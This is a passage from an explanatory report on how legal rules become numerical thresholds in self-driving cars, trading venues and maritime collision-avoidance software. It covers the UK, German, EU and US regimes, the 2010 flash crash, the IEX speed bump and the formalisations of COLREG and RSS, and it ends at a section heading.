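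| Who decides where it may drive itself? | The minister, in the authorisation | An authority under state law approves the operating area | States, some of which require permits |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation depend on whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines driving legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is less strict than the EU's unconditional requirement to comply with traffic rules, and probably more realistic, since no software will read every faded road marking correctly. But somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

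For safety, the Act gives part of that job to a statement of safety principles, which the transport minister writes after consulting industry, road users and road safety groups. Either House of Parliament can block the statement. The Act sets two aims for it: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The minister chooses the principles themselves, and the minister's department called for evidence on them in 2025. The wider regime was still incomplete in July 2026, when *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (Gardner, 2026) listed secondary legislation, guidance and regulatory processes among the work to come.

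The second aim depends partly on how many people use the vehicles and how they would have travelled otherwise. A car that drives better than its passengers would have driven improves road safety, but it could increase crashes if it draws people off trains. A manufacturer's test results cannot show which will happen, so the minister has to judge.

German federal law is more specific about what a car should do when it cannot obey a traffic rule. According to an overview from the University of York, Germany adapted its Road Traffic Act to highly and fully automated vehicles in 2017, and amendments in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. A driverless vehicle must be able to follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe, and suggest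 a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve the manoeuvre remotely.

For example, a delivery van may block a lane beside a solid white line. A human driver would look ahead and go round. The German legislature has decided that a self-driving car should wait and ask a human supervisor. The manufacturer still programs the manoeuvre the car suggests, and the supervisor sees the situation through data from the car, but the supervisor decides whether to break the rule. The same statute ranks some harms in case the car cannot avoid all of them.

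In the United States, federal law governs the vehicle and the states govern driving. Federal safety standards have to be specific and objective, which is one reason Sidley expects the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. No federal standard yet sets out how an ADS should drive, so a company can certify a car to every federal standard without showing an official how it merges or gives way. If the car's behaviour is later found to be a safety defect, NHTSA can press for a recall.

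States set their own rules, which vary. California requires permits for testing and deployment, while other states require little beyond insurance, registration and compliance with traffic law. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter titled "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws", according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The agency plans to take comments until at least July 2027, so companies are encoding the laws of many states before they have federal advice on how to do it.

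### The driving policy

Traffic law leaves many driving decisions open, and the manufacturer settles them in what engineers call the driving policy. This part of an ADS determines which manoeuvres the vehicle makes, including when to change lanes, how large a gap to accept and whether to edge forward at a junction. The European Commission calls such choices tactical functions and distinguishes them from steering and braking corrections, which happen within milliseconds.

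Suppose a car has to turn across oncoming traffic moving at 50 km/h. If its policy requires an 8-second gap, the nearest oncoming car must be at least 111 metres away when the turn begins. If the policy requires 6 seconds, 83 metres is enough. On a busy road, the 8-second car may wait through several usable gaps while drivers behind it lose patience. The 6-second car gets through sooner but will more often make an oncoming driver ease off the accelerator. Either policy could satisfy a duty to give way, and a careful and competent driver might choose either gap.

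The EU regulation sets some numerical limits. When an ADS stops the vehicle after a fault, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless the failure is severe. If the vehicle carries standing passengers and no specific traffic rule applies, its combined horizontal acceleration should normally stay below 2.4 metres per second squared. These limits mostly protect people inside the vehicle. The regulation requires only "appropriate distances" from other road users, so the company chooses a distance or a formula to calculate it.

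The manufacturer also sets the conditions in which the system may operate, such as rain, darkness or types of road. These conditions help determine which traffic rules the policy has to handle, since a car that never leaves the motorway needs no rule for zebra crossings. The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for judging the remaining risk, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the technology, as it is required to do. The approval authority then assesses the criteria the manufacturer has proposed.

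In newer systems, it is harder to trace who wrote the rules. In an "end-to-end" system, a single AI model handles everything from interpreting camera images to choosing manoeuvres. Its engineers may never write down a gap of 6 or 8 seconds, because the model learns one in training. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems can respond flexibly and cost less to deploy, but that outsiders struggle to see how they reach decisions or to reproduce their behaviour. It proposed identifying the main problems before considering requirements specific to these systems.

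Even if a learned gap is only a habit, the company is responsible for it because the company selects the training data, tests the result and decides whether to release it. Sandhu and colleagues explain that the UN texts also assume an ADS does not change its driving by learning on the road. The policy therefore stays the same until the company installs another.

### What companies publish

Carmakers publish more about how they judge safety than about how their cars drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, releases crash data and papers on its safety methods. It has published a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver and compares the model's responses in simulated collisions with those of its own system. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, went further in 2017 with a paper that gives formulas for safe distances, but the paper doesn't state which reaction time and braking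 force are used for a particular car.

Companies generally keep their source code, training data, exact thresholds and how they weigh progress against caution private. One reason is commercial, since a competitor could copy a policy that took years of driving to refine. Another is safety, since a pedestrian or driver who knew exactly when a car would yield could exploit it. The safety argument is weaker for ordinary rules, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist, where the cyclist would benefit from knowing what to expect.

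Approval authorities see much more than the public. In the EU, a manufacturer has to describe how it determines the logic of the ADS, which scenarios it tested, what it found and how uncertain the results are. The owner and the transport operator receive an operating manual that covers functions, restrictions and maintenance. The regulation does not entitle people outside the car to a copy of the manual, although the car's driving policy affects them as much as it affects the passengers.

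Occasionally a threshold becomes public because a regulator objects to it. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires a supervising driver and so is not an ADS, once had a setting that let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, though state law required a full stop. Tesla's engineers had written the rule to apply only if the software detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby and the roads had low speed limits. The details came out in the documents for a 2022 recall.

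## Who writes the rules for trading algorithms?

Carmakers keep most of their thresholds private, but a US stock exchange has to publish the rules its software applies, sometimes including the formulas. Those rules govern trading algorithms, programs that decide what to buy or sell, when, and at what price. The algorithms send orders to the exchange, which keeps an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell a particular stock. A program called the matching engine compares each new order with the book and carries out a trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's.

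Most stock exchanges match orders by price-time priority. The best price trades first, and among orders at the same price the earliest trades first. Suppose algorithm A offers 100 shares at $50.01. A second later B offers 100 at $50.00, and then C does the same. If a buyer orders 150 shares at up to $50.01, B sells 100 and C sells 50. A arrived first but sells nothing, because its price was worse. B sells more than C only because its order arrived earlier, so the rule gives firms a reason to spend money on speed. Some futures markets instead divide a trade among the orders at the best price in proportion to their size, which rewards large orders.

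The tick size, the smallest permitted step between prices, affects how much an early place in the queue is worth. If the tick is one cent, another algorithm can overtake B only by offering $49.99, a cent less per share. If the tick were a hundredth of a cent, it could overtake B by offering just a hundredth of a cent less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sets the minimum tick for stocks. It once ordered a pilot programme to test how a wider tick would affect trading in smaller companies, according to IEX's *Equity Consolidated Data Plans (“SIP” Plans)*.

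Exchanges also choose which order types to accept. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will take, while the price of a pegged order moves automatically with the market. Some orders can be hidden from other traders. On IEX, a small US exchange, a displayed order trades before a hidden one at the same price, even if the hidden one came first. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors’ Exchange, LLC* (2016) describes this and other details of IEX's design. It also includes a complaint from the New York Stock Exchange that traders could combine instructions for IEX's limit orders in hundreds of ways.

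The exchange writes the rule of price-time priority once and builds it into its matching engine, so no trading firm can break it. A firm's algorithm only sends messages, and the exchange does the matching. Shipbuilders, by contrast, each program their own version of COLREG, and carmakers their own version of the duty to give way. The trading firm still writes its algorithm's strategy, and the exchange will carry out its orders whether or not they are sensible.

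### Who approves an exchange's rules?

US law treats exchanges as self-regulatory organisations, companies that make and enforce rules for their own members. They must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, federal appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains that the SEC generally has 45 days to approve or reject a proposal and can give itself another 45. It must approve any rule consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits "unfair discrimination" between customers or brokers and unnecessary burdens on competition. Some changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them.

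The exchange thus drafts the rules, and the SEC mostly edits them and can reject them. In April 2026, for example, the SEC approved Nasdaq's proposal to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays, having already approved similar proposals from two other exchanges, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Nasdaq's software will reject a night-time limit order priced too far from a reference price. PRIA's *Nasdaq Goes Nearly 24/7* gives the maximum distance as 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater.

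The European Union puts more of its rules for trading algorithms into legislation. MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, leaves the details to technical standards that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts and the European Commission adopts. One standard, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms, limit the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. But each firm sets its own limits on price and volume.

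Under RTS 7, trading venues' systems must handle at least twice the highest message rate of the previous five years. Venues must also be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. When legislators revised MiFID II, they asked ESMA for new standards on these halts, and ESMA consulted on a recast of RTS 7 in July 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025). ESMA sent its draft to the European Commission in April 2025. The draft gives venues more detailed guidance on calibrating their halts, according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*. Venues do the calibration themselves, so two European venues that trade the same share can halt trading at different prices.

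### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The United States had a similar patchwork of trading halts in 2010. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow Jones index of large companies fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss and ended the day 348 points lower. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official investigation, which found two separate shortages of buyers and sellers, one in futures and one in individual stocks.

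The trouble in futures began at 2:32 p.m., when a large investor started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the target for the next would be 900, rising to 3,600 if 40,000 had. Whoever set it up treated heavy volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling.

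High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. After about nine minutes they began selling them aggressively. This raised the volume, so the investor's algorithm sold faster. The firms then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which added more volume but no lasting buyers. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts in total. That was less than 1% of the number early in the day, according to the official report as quoted in *The Flash Crash*. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

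Individual stocks kept falling. The NYSE had put Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M into a slower trading mode under its own rules, but orders moved to other venues that had not slowed. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. This account comes from CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchange and had an interest in pointing to problems elsewhere. Still, its timings show the futures were already rising while these stocks were falling.

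A rule meant to keep markets orderly made trades at one cent possible. It required market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, to keep quotes in the order book. Some complied with "stub quotes" at prices such as a penny or $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the other orders were gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left, so the matching engines used them.

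Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares changed hands, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 price. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled those trades after the market closed. They chose the 60% cutoff after the trades had happened, so an investor who had sold 55% below the earlier price had to bear the loss.

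Regulators have to enforce some rules after traders break them. An exchange's matching engine can't block spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, because a spoofing order looks like any other when it arrives. Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities accused of contributing to the 2010 flash crash, pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

### Price bands and trading halts

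Two weeks after the crash, the chair of the SEC testified that the agency had worked with the exchanges on pausing trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The first version paused trading after a stock moved 10% within five minutes, by which time some investors had already traded at bad prices. According to a later SEC account, the exchanges and FINRA filed a replacement in April 2011 called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a price band and adds pauses. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

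For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below a reference price, which is roughly the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most other shares above $3 it is 10%. Suppose a large company's reference price is $40:

1. The band runs from $38 to $42, and every exchange has to prevent trades outside it.
2. Heavy selling brings the lowest offer on any exchange down to $38, and nobody buys. A 15-second clock starts.
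3. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38, or the sellers withdraw, normal trading resumes.
4. If 15 seconds pass without either, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.

With a price band like this, no exchange could have executed a trade in Accenture shares at one cent. A pause also applies across venues, so orders can't be routed around it as they were in 2010. New exchanges have to accept the same rules. The SEC (2026), for example, made joining the plan a condition of approving the Texas Stock Exchange. However, the reference price moves with the market, so a stock that falls slowly enough can lose a third of its value in a day without triggering a pause.

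The percentages are a compromise, because a narrower band would stop more errors but also interrupt trading when a company publishes bad news and its share price ought to fall. Smaller stocks get wider bands because their prices normally move more. The exchanges originally doubled the percentages near the opening and closing of the market for the same reason. In 2019, the SEC approved the exchanges' proposal to end the doubling at the opening and, for some stocks, at the close.

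The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) records that one commenter on that change wanted fund advisers and brokers to have seats on the committee that runs the plan. The request is reasonable because the exchanges and FINRA write the thresholds and also review how well they work. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands. That may well be right, but an investor who lost money during a trading pause might have looked for different things in the data.

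The exchanges are now writing thresholds for overnight trading, a market that barely exists yet. They expected it to start on 6 December 2026 and run from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the SEC has approved separate price bands for those hours. PRIA's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) gives the width for stocks at $1 or more as 20%, with a minimum of $3. If a stock's reference prices are both $50, the band runs from $40 to $60. At $10 the minimum applies, and the band runs from $7 to $13, or 30% each way. The exchanges intend to collect data and propose revised bands for late 2027.

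A separate rule halts trading across the whole stock market after a large fall. In 2010 it required a fall of roughly 10% in the Dow, which fell only about 9%, so trading continued. The exchanges and FINRA then proposed lower triggers based on the S&P 500, and the SEC approved them in 2012. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% trigger stopped the market four times in March 2020.

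### The IEX speed bump

Price bands apply on every exchange, but exchanges can compete by writing different matching rules. IEX built its business on a rule that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay comes from a 38-mile coil of optical fibre and the remaining distance to the matching engine. Price data from other exchanges reaches IEX without passing through the coil.

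Suppose buyers elsewhere are offering at most $49.99 and sellers are asking at least $50.01, and an investor leaves a hidden order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $50.00. Prices elsewhere then fall to $49.97 and $49.99. A very fast trader who notices first could sell to the investor at $50.00 and buy the shares back at $49.99, which is called latency arbitrage. The coil delays the fast trader's order while IEX's software lowers the investor's price to the new midpoint, $49.98, which removes the profit. Data takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, so the coil's 350-microsecond delay is just long enough.

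IEX applied to become an exchange in 2015. The SEC received 474 comments, and the critics included the exchange operators NYSE, Nasdaq and BATS, as well as Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trader and market maker. They objected that IEX would favour hidden orders over displayed ones, which other traders rely on to judge prices. They also argued that IEX's delay on orders broke a rule requiring exchanges to respond immediately. The SEC had written in 2005 that "immediate" ruled out any intentional device that caused a delay.

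The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 and, on the same day, issued a new interpretation that allows a deliberate delay if it is too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's prices. The SEC reasoned that IEX's delay did not unfairly discriminate because it applied to all users, nobody could pay to avoid it, and anyone could use the pegged orders it protected.

Critics also attacked a pegged order type that offers a less generous price when IEX's formula predicts a price change, saying that IEX was exercising judgement that belongs to brokers. The SEC answered that the order's "hardcoded conditionality" left IEX no discretion, since the formula was in its rulebook and IEX would have to file any change. This is true of each trade, but IEX exercised plenty of judgement when it chose the formula.

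IEX later extended the protection to displayed orders. Citadel sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2022). According to evidence in the case, 24% of trading on IEX took place during the 0.007% of the day when its formula detected an unstable price. Ordinary investors were very unlikely to have traded at those moments so often by chance.

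The next dispute concerned options, contracts that give a right to buy or sell a security at a set price. In September 2025 the SEC approved an IEX options exchange on which only market makers can have their prices protected. IEX cancels or changes a market maker's outdated price if trading at it would cost the market maker money, but lets the trade go ahead if the price favours the market maker. Citadel's lawyer told the court that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

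Citadel lost again in May 2026, when Rosenbaum accepted the SEC's reasons for treating market makers differently. Market makers supply over 99% of the orders and quotes in options markets, must quote continuously, and may need to change thousands of prices when a single stock moves. If they lose less to faster traders, they can offer everyone better prices. Five market makers had described these losses in comments to the SEC, and one reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce them.

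The court only had to decide whether the SEC's conclusion was reasonable, and it expressly declined to say whether that conclusion was the best reading of the evidence. IEX also had no trading data to offer, because its options exchange hadn't opened. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the rule is lawful, but much weaker evidence that ordinary investors will get better prices.

### Do exchanges favour the traders who pay them?

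Exchanges earn money from the firms that trade on them, and trading firms sometimes own part of an exchange. In 2026, for example, the exchange 24X filed a change to give Shinhan Securities, a South Korean broker, voting shares in its parent company. An exchange could therefore be tempted to write rules that suit its owners, its best customers or itself.

IEX's first application supports the suspicion that exchanges write rules in their own favour. IEX advertised its fairness, but under the original design its service for forwarding orders to other exchanges would have skipped the delay that competing brokers faced. Several competitors objected, and public comment led IEX to add a second delay, between its forwarding service and its matching engine, before approval. The SEC found that this removed the advantage.

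The usual reply to the charge is that rules limit who can control a US exchange. At IEX, a member firm can own at most 20% of any class of the parent company's shares, and any other investor at most 40%, though the parent's board can waive the 40% limit with the SEC's approval. No shareholder can normally cast more than 20% of the votes. Members choose at least a fifth of the exchange's directors, and most directors must be independent. These limits make it hard for one firm to capture the exchange. They have less effect on fees, because the exchange can still depend on the few firms that send it most of its orders, even if no trader controls it.

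Another reply is that traders want different things, so a rule that pleases some will anger others. Citadel, a market maker that handles about 30% of US options trading, opposed a rule that protects market makers. Its systems are faster than those of most other market makers, so it stood to lose some of its lead. Three options exchanges that expected to compete with IEX supported Citadel in court, and a smaller market maker supported the SEC. Opponents this rich will probably notice a self-serving rule.

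But this protection works best when the loser is also a large firm. None of the 474 comments on IEX's application addressed the substance of its governance, which determines who writes all its later rules. The charge is also partly correct even where the SEC approves a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that the agency acknowledged the options mechanism directly benefits some market makers over other participants. The law allows such favouritism if the SEC reasonably finds it fair.

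Investors who dislike an exchange's rules can't always avoid them. US exchanges generally may not carry out a trade at a worse price than a competitor is displaying, so they often have to send orders to that competitor. The exchange IEX has only about 3% of the stock market, but because of this requirement its rules also apply to traders who never chose it. In 2026 the SEC proposed scrapping the requirement for stocks. Brokers would then be freer to avoid an exchange whose matching rules they distrust, but their customers would lose the guarantee of a price at least as good as the best one displayed.

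## How does a legal rule become a number in software?

An exchange can write "the earliest order trades first" straight into its matching engine because it records when each order arrives. A programmer has no comparable measurement for whether a ship has taken "early and substantial action", so someone first has to formalise the phrase by turning it into conditions that a computer can test. Engineers choose a rule, list its conditions, define each condition by something a sensor can measure, pick the thresholds, and test the result on recorded or simulated traffic.

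### A crossing encounter in temporal logic

Krasowski and Althoff applied these steps to COLREG in their 2021 paper, *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*. They used temporal logic, a notation for stating when something is true, such as "at some point in the next two minutes".

In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear. Krasowski and Althoff limited their formula to deep, open water with good visibility and no marked channels. This made the problem manageable, but a builder who used the formula in a busy strait would be applying it outside those conditions.

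They then replaced the word "crossing" with three predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment:

- The two ships could collide within 420 seconds if both held their course and speed.
- The other ship lies to the right, between 5 and 112.5 degrees clockwise from the bow.
- The other ship is heading from right to left.

The 112.5-degree figure comes from COLREG, but the 5 degrees and the 420 seconds do not. COLREG treats a faster ship as overtaking when it approaches from further behind than 112.5 degrees.

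Two ships may be on a collision course for a few seconds while one of them is turning anyway, so the formula also has to say how long the encounter must last. With Krasowski and Althoff's values filled in, and their longer names abbreviated, it reads:

`G( (¬crossing ∧ G[10,60] crossing) ⇒ ( F[0,120] turn ∧ F[60,180] ¬crossing ) )`

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". The numbers in square brackets limit either one to a period in seconds. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ⇒ mean "not", "and" and "if … then". The formula means that if a crossing encounter begins and lasts for a minute, the ship must make a large turn to starboard, of at least 20 degrees, within two minutes of the start. The encounter must also be over at some moment between one and three minutes from the start.

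The 420 seconds determine how far apart the ships are when the duty begins. Two ships that cross at right angles at 15 knots each approach one another at about 21 knots, so seven minutes before they would collide, they are about 2.5 nautical miles apart. Some of the seafarers whom Miyoshi and colleagues surveyed wanted ships to act at 6 miles. For that, an engineer would have to raise the limit to about 17 minutes. Krasowski and Althoff call their figures "user-defined" and say they based them on COLREG and expert knowledge.

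Krasowski and Althoff tested their six formalised rules on radio position reports from more than 1,200 ships off the US coasts in January 2019. On average, 98% of the ships obeyed all six. This supports the numbers in the rules less than it seems to, because an if-then formula counts as satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. A ship that is never on a collision course therefore complies perfectly, which logicians call vacuous compliance. Krasowski and Althoff had expected a high rate, because ships on the open sea have plenty of room to stay apart. A harder test would include only ships that had to give way, and measure how far and how early they turned.

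### Different numbers for the same words

Other engineers have translated the same phrases differently. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues wrote a set of tests for collision-avoidance software. They work at DNV, a classification society.

| Phrase in COLREG | Krasowski and Althoff | Pedersen and colleagues |
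|---|---|---|
| "Ample time" | Act when a collision is possible within 420 seconds | Keep the zones around the two ships from touching; a zone gets longer as its ship goes faster |
| "Safe speed" | Anything from 0 to 20 metres per second | A ceiling that falls in poor visibility, in dense traffic and near the shore |
| "Readily apparent" change of course | At least 20 degrees | A minimum that the tester sets, lower in narrow channels |

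Twenty metres per second is about 39 knots, faster than almost any cargo ship can go. The first version of "safe speed" permits practically any forward speed, which may be reasonable on an empty ocean but gives no guidance elsewhere. The DNV version is closer to what a careful officer would do, but somebody has to choose its three coefficients, which set how much weight to give visibility, traffic and the shore. Those choices involve the judgement that COLREG left in the phrase "safe speed".

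Courts have also put a number on "readily apparent". *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports that case law requires a turn of at least 35 degrees, and that common practice often requires at least 30. When ships meeting head-on have collided, courts have held that turning too little was partly to blame. A ship that turns 25 degrees would pass Krasowski and Althoff's test, but its owner could still lose in court.

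COLREG also doesn't define the boundaries between types of encounter, and engineers draw them in several ways, according to *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020). Krasowski and Althoff report that most researchers count another ship as dead ahead if it is within either 5 or 10 degrees of the bow. Suppose a ship approaches from 7 degrees to port on a nearly opposite course. With the 10-degree setting, the software treats the encounter as head-on and turns to starboard, but with the 5-degree setting it treats its own ship as the stand-on vessel and holds its course.

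Parts of COLREG are too loosely specified to translate directly into software. For this reason, Krasowski and Althoff left the stand-on vessel's last-minute duty to avoid a collision out of their first version. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) adds it, and defines an emergency as a situation in which the other ship could reach the autonomous ship's path within 180 seconds. They found nothing in COLREG that would let them verify that a manoeuvre minimises the risk, so they designed three emergency manoeuvres themselves. For example, if the other ship is coming from almost straight ahead, the autonomous ship turns 90 degrees.

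A translator can also misread the law, in which case software proven to obey the resulting formula may still break the law. Suppose ship A overtakes ship B on B's starboard side. As A draws level, the situation looks like a crossing in which B must give way. Rule 13(d) of COLREG prevents this reading by requiring A to keep clear until it is past, however the angle between the ships changes. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Krasowski and Althoff let a stand-on vessel become the give-way vessel when the other ship changes course, which may breach this rule.

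Pedersen and colleagues score compliance from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 is a pass. In one of their simulations, a ship had to hold its course for one vessel and turn to starboard for another. It sailed a full circle before turning, yet scored 1 on the rule about holding its course. The circle kept the ships apart, but few officers watching would have said that the ship held its course.

Woerner and colleagues expect the software's designer to tune such scores during development and the certifying organisation to tune them during certification. Researchers' numbers can also spread by reuse. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2026), Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues trained a simulated ship with the same 20 degrees and 420 seconds that Krasowski and Althoff had chosen in 2021. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies formalised COLREG rules to the real-time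 monitoring of ships. No maritime authority chose the 20 degrees or the 420 seconds, but they could become a standard because they are published and convenient.

### The minimum following distance for cars

The best-known formalisation of driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in a 2017 Mobileye paper. Its duties include giving way and driving carefully where the view is blocked, but the simplest is not to hit the car in front.

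RSS assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and until then it is still accelerating. The minimum gap is:

`d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))`

The symbols mean:

- d is the minimum gap in metres.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, in metres per second.
- t is the rear car's response time in seconds.
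- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car might apply. Like a and b_min, it is in metres per second squared.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third gives its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, because the front car is much faster, the "max" sets the gap to zero.

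Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5, a = 3 and b_max = 8. The answer then depends on b_min:

| | b_min = 4 | b_min = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **43.2 m** | **23.9 m** |

Changing one number nearly halves the gap. British drivers learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. The first setting leaves slightly more than that, and the second leaves much less. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with the first setting and about 2,500 with the second.

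The rear car won't hit the front one as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max and the rear car always manages to brake at b_min or harder. Mathematics can't show that these assumptions hold on a particular road. A car that relies on braking at 6 metres per second squared needs good tyres and a good surface, and its passengers will notice when it brakes that hard.

### Who sets b_min?

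Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote that regulation should determine the parameters. They suggested that regulators could set different values for automated and human-driven cars, and for wet or icy roads. But the UN regulations of June 2026 list no such values, so the manufacturer chooses them, and the approval authority can question the choice.

An industry standard, IEEE 2846, settles part of the matter. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published it in 2022. An engineer from Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group. For a set of common driving situations, the standard lists what a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. When one car follows another, for example, the model must include a limit on how hard the front car might brake.

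The standard doesn't give the value of that limit. One company could assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, while another assumes 9. In the example above, with b_min = 4, the first company's car would need a gap of about 35 metres and the second's about 46, and both could conform to the standard. The list also doesn't specify how hard a company's own car should brake when following (b_min), because it concerns other road users.

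This makes IEEE 2846 more useful to an assessor than to a passenger. An assessor can ask the company for each figure on the list and the evidence behind it, but a passenger who knows only that a car conforms to the standard can't tell how closely it will follow a lorry.

### What resists formalisation in Dutch and British traffic law

A rule about following distance is relatively easy to turn into a number because it is about physics. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines Dutch traffic law and finds much of it suitable for a computer to apply. The body of law is fairly small and stable, most rules have a clear if-then form, and they hardly ever depend on what a driver was thinking.

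Some of the difficult rules are vague even to people, such as the ban on unnecessary noise and the duty to keep right "as much as possible". Others are clear to people but depend on things that are hard to detect with sensors. For example, road users may not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who walk with difficulty. A car must be able to recognise a funeral procession before a numerical threshold can help it follow the rule.

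A vague word in a legal rule can depend on a physical quantity. In Dutch law, a yellow light means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 38 metres to stop if "reasonably" means braking at 4 metres per second squared, and 30 metres if it means 6. If the car is 34 metres away when the light changes, it may drive on under the first figure but must stop under the second. An engineer who chooses a braking figure for following other cars may also be deciding when the car must stop for a yellow light.

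Dutch law also has a vaguer, general rule that forbids causing danger or impeding traffic, and it overrides the specific ones. A developer who chooses a cautious number can therefore still break the law. Google once capped its self-driving cars at 25 miles per hour on roads with a limit of 35. In 2015, police in California stopped one that was doing 24 with a queue of traffic behind it. Prakken thinks this would have broken the Dutch rule too.

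Britain has a similar mixture of precise and flexible rules. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, trace it to the division between vehicle regulation and traffic law. Legislators wrote precise technical rules for manufacturers but held drivers to flexible standards such as "due care and attention". An automated driving system has to satisfy both, and meeting the technical rules isn't enough to meet the standards for drivers.

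McLachlan and colleagues translated 23 British road rules into Boolean logic, which connects simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". Some rules raised questions that could not be answered from the text. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers to use all their mirrors throughout the journey. A car with rear-facing cameras may have no use for mirrors, so a literal translation would be pointless. The law also makes the driver responsible for children's seat belts. If there is no driver, legislators could require the car to check the belts and stay still until they are fastened, or they could make an adult passenger responsible. An engineer who programs the car to stay still has in effect made that decision for the legislators.

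*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) proposes a legal study of the rules as part of its method for writing them in temporal logic. This is sensible, since many of the decisions above are legal ones that programmers end up making. But lawyers can only narrow the range of acceptable readings, and if a statute gives no braking figure, they can't get one from it.

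### Rules that a system learns

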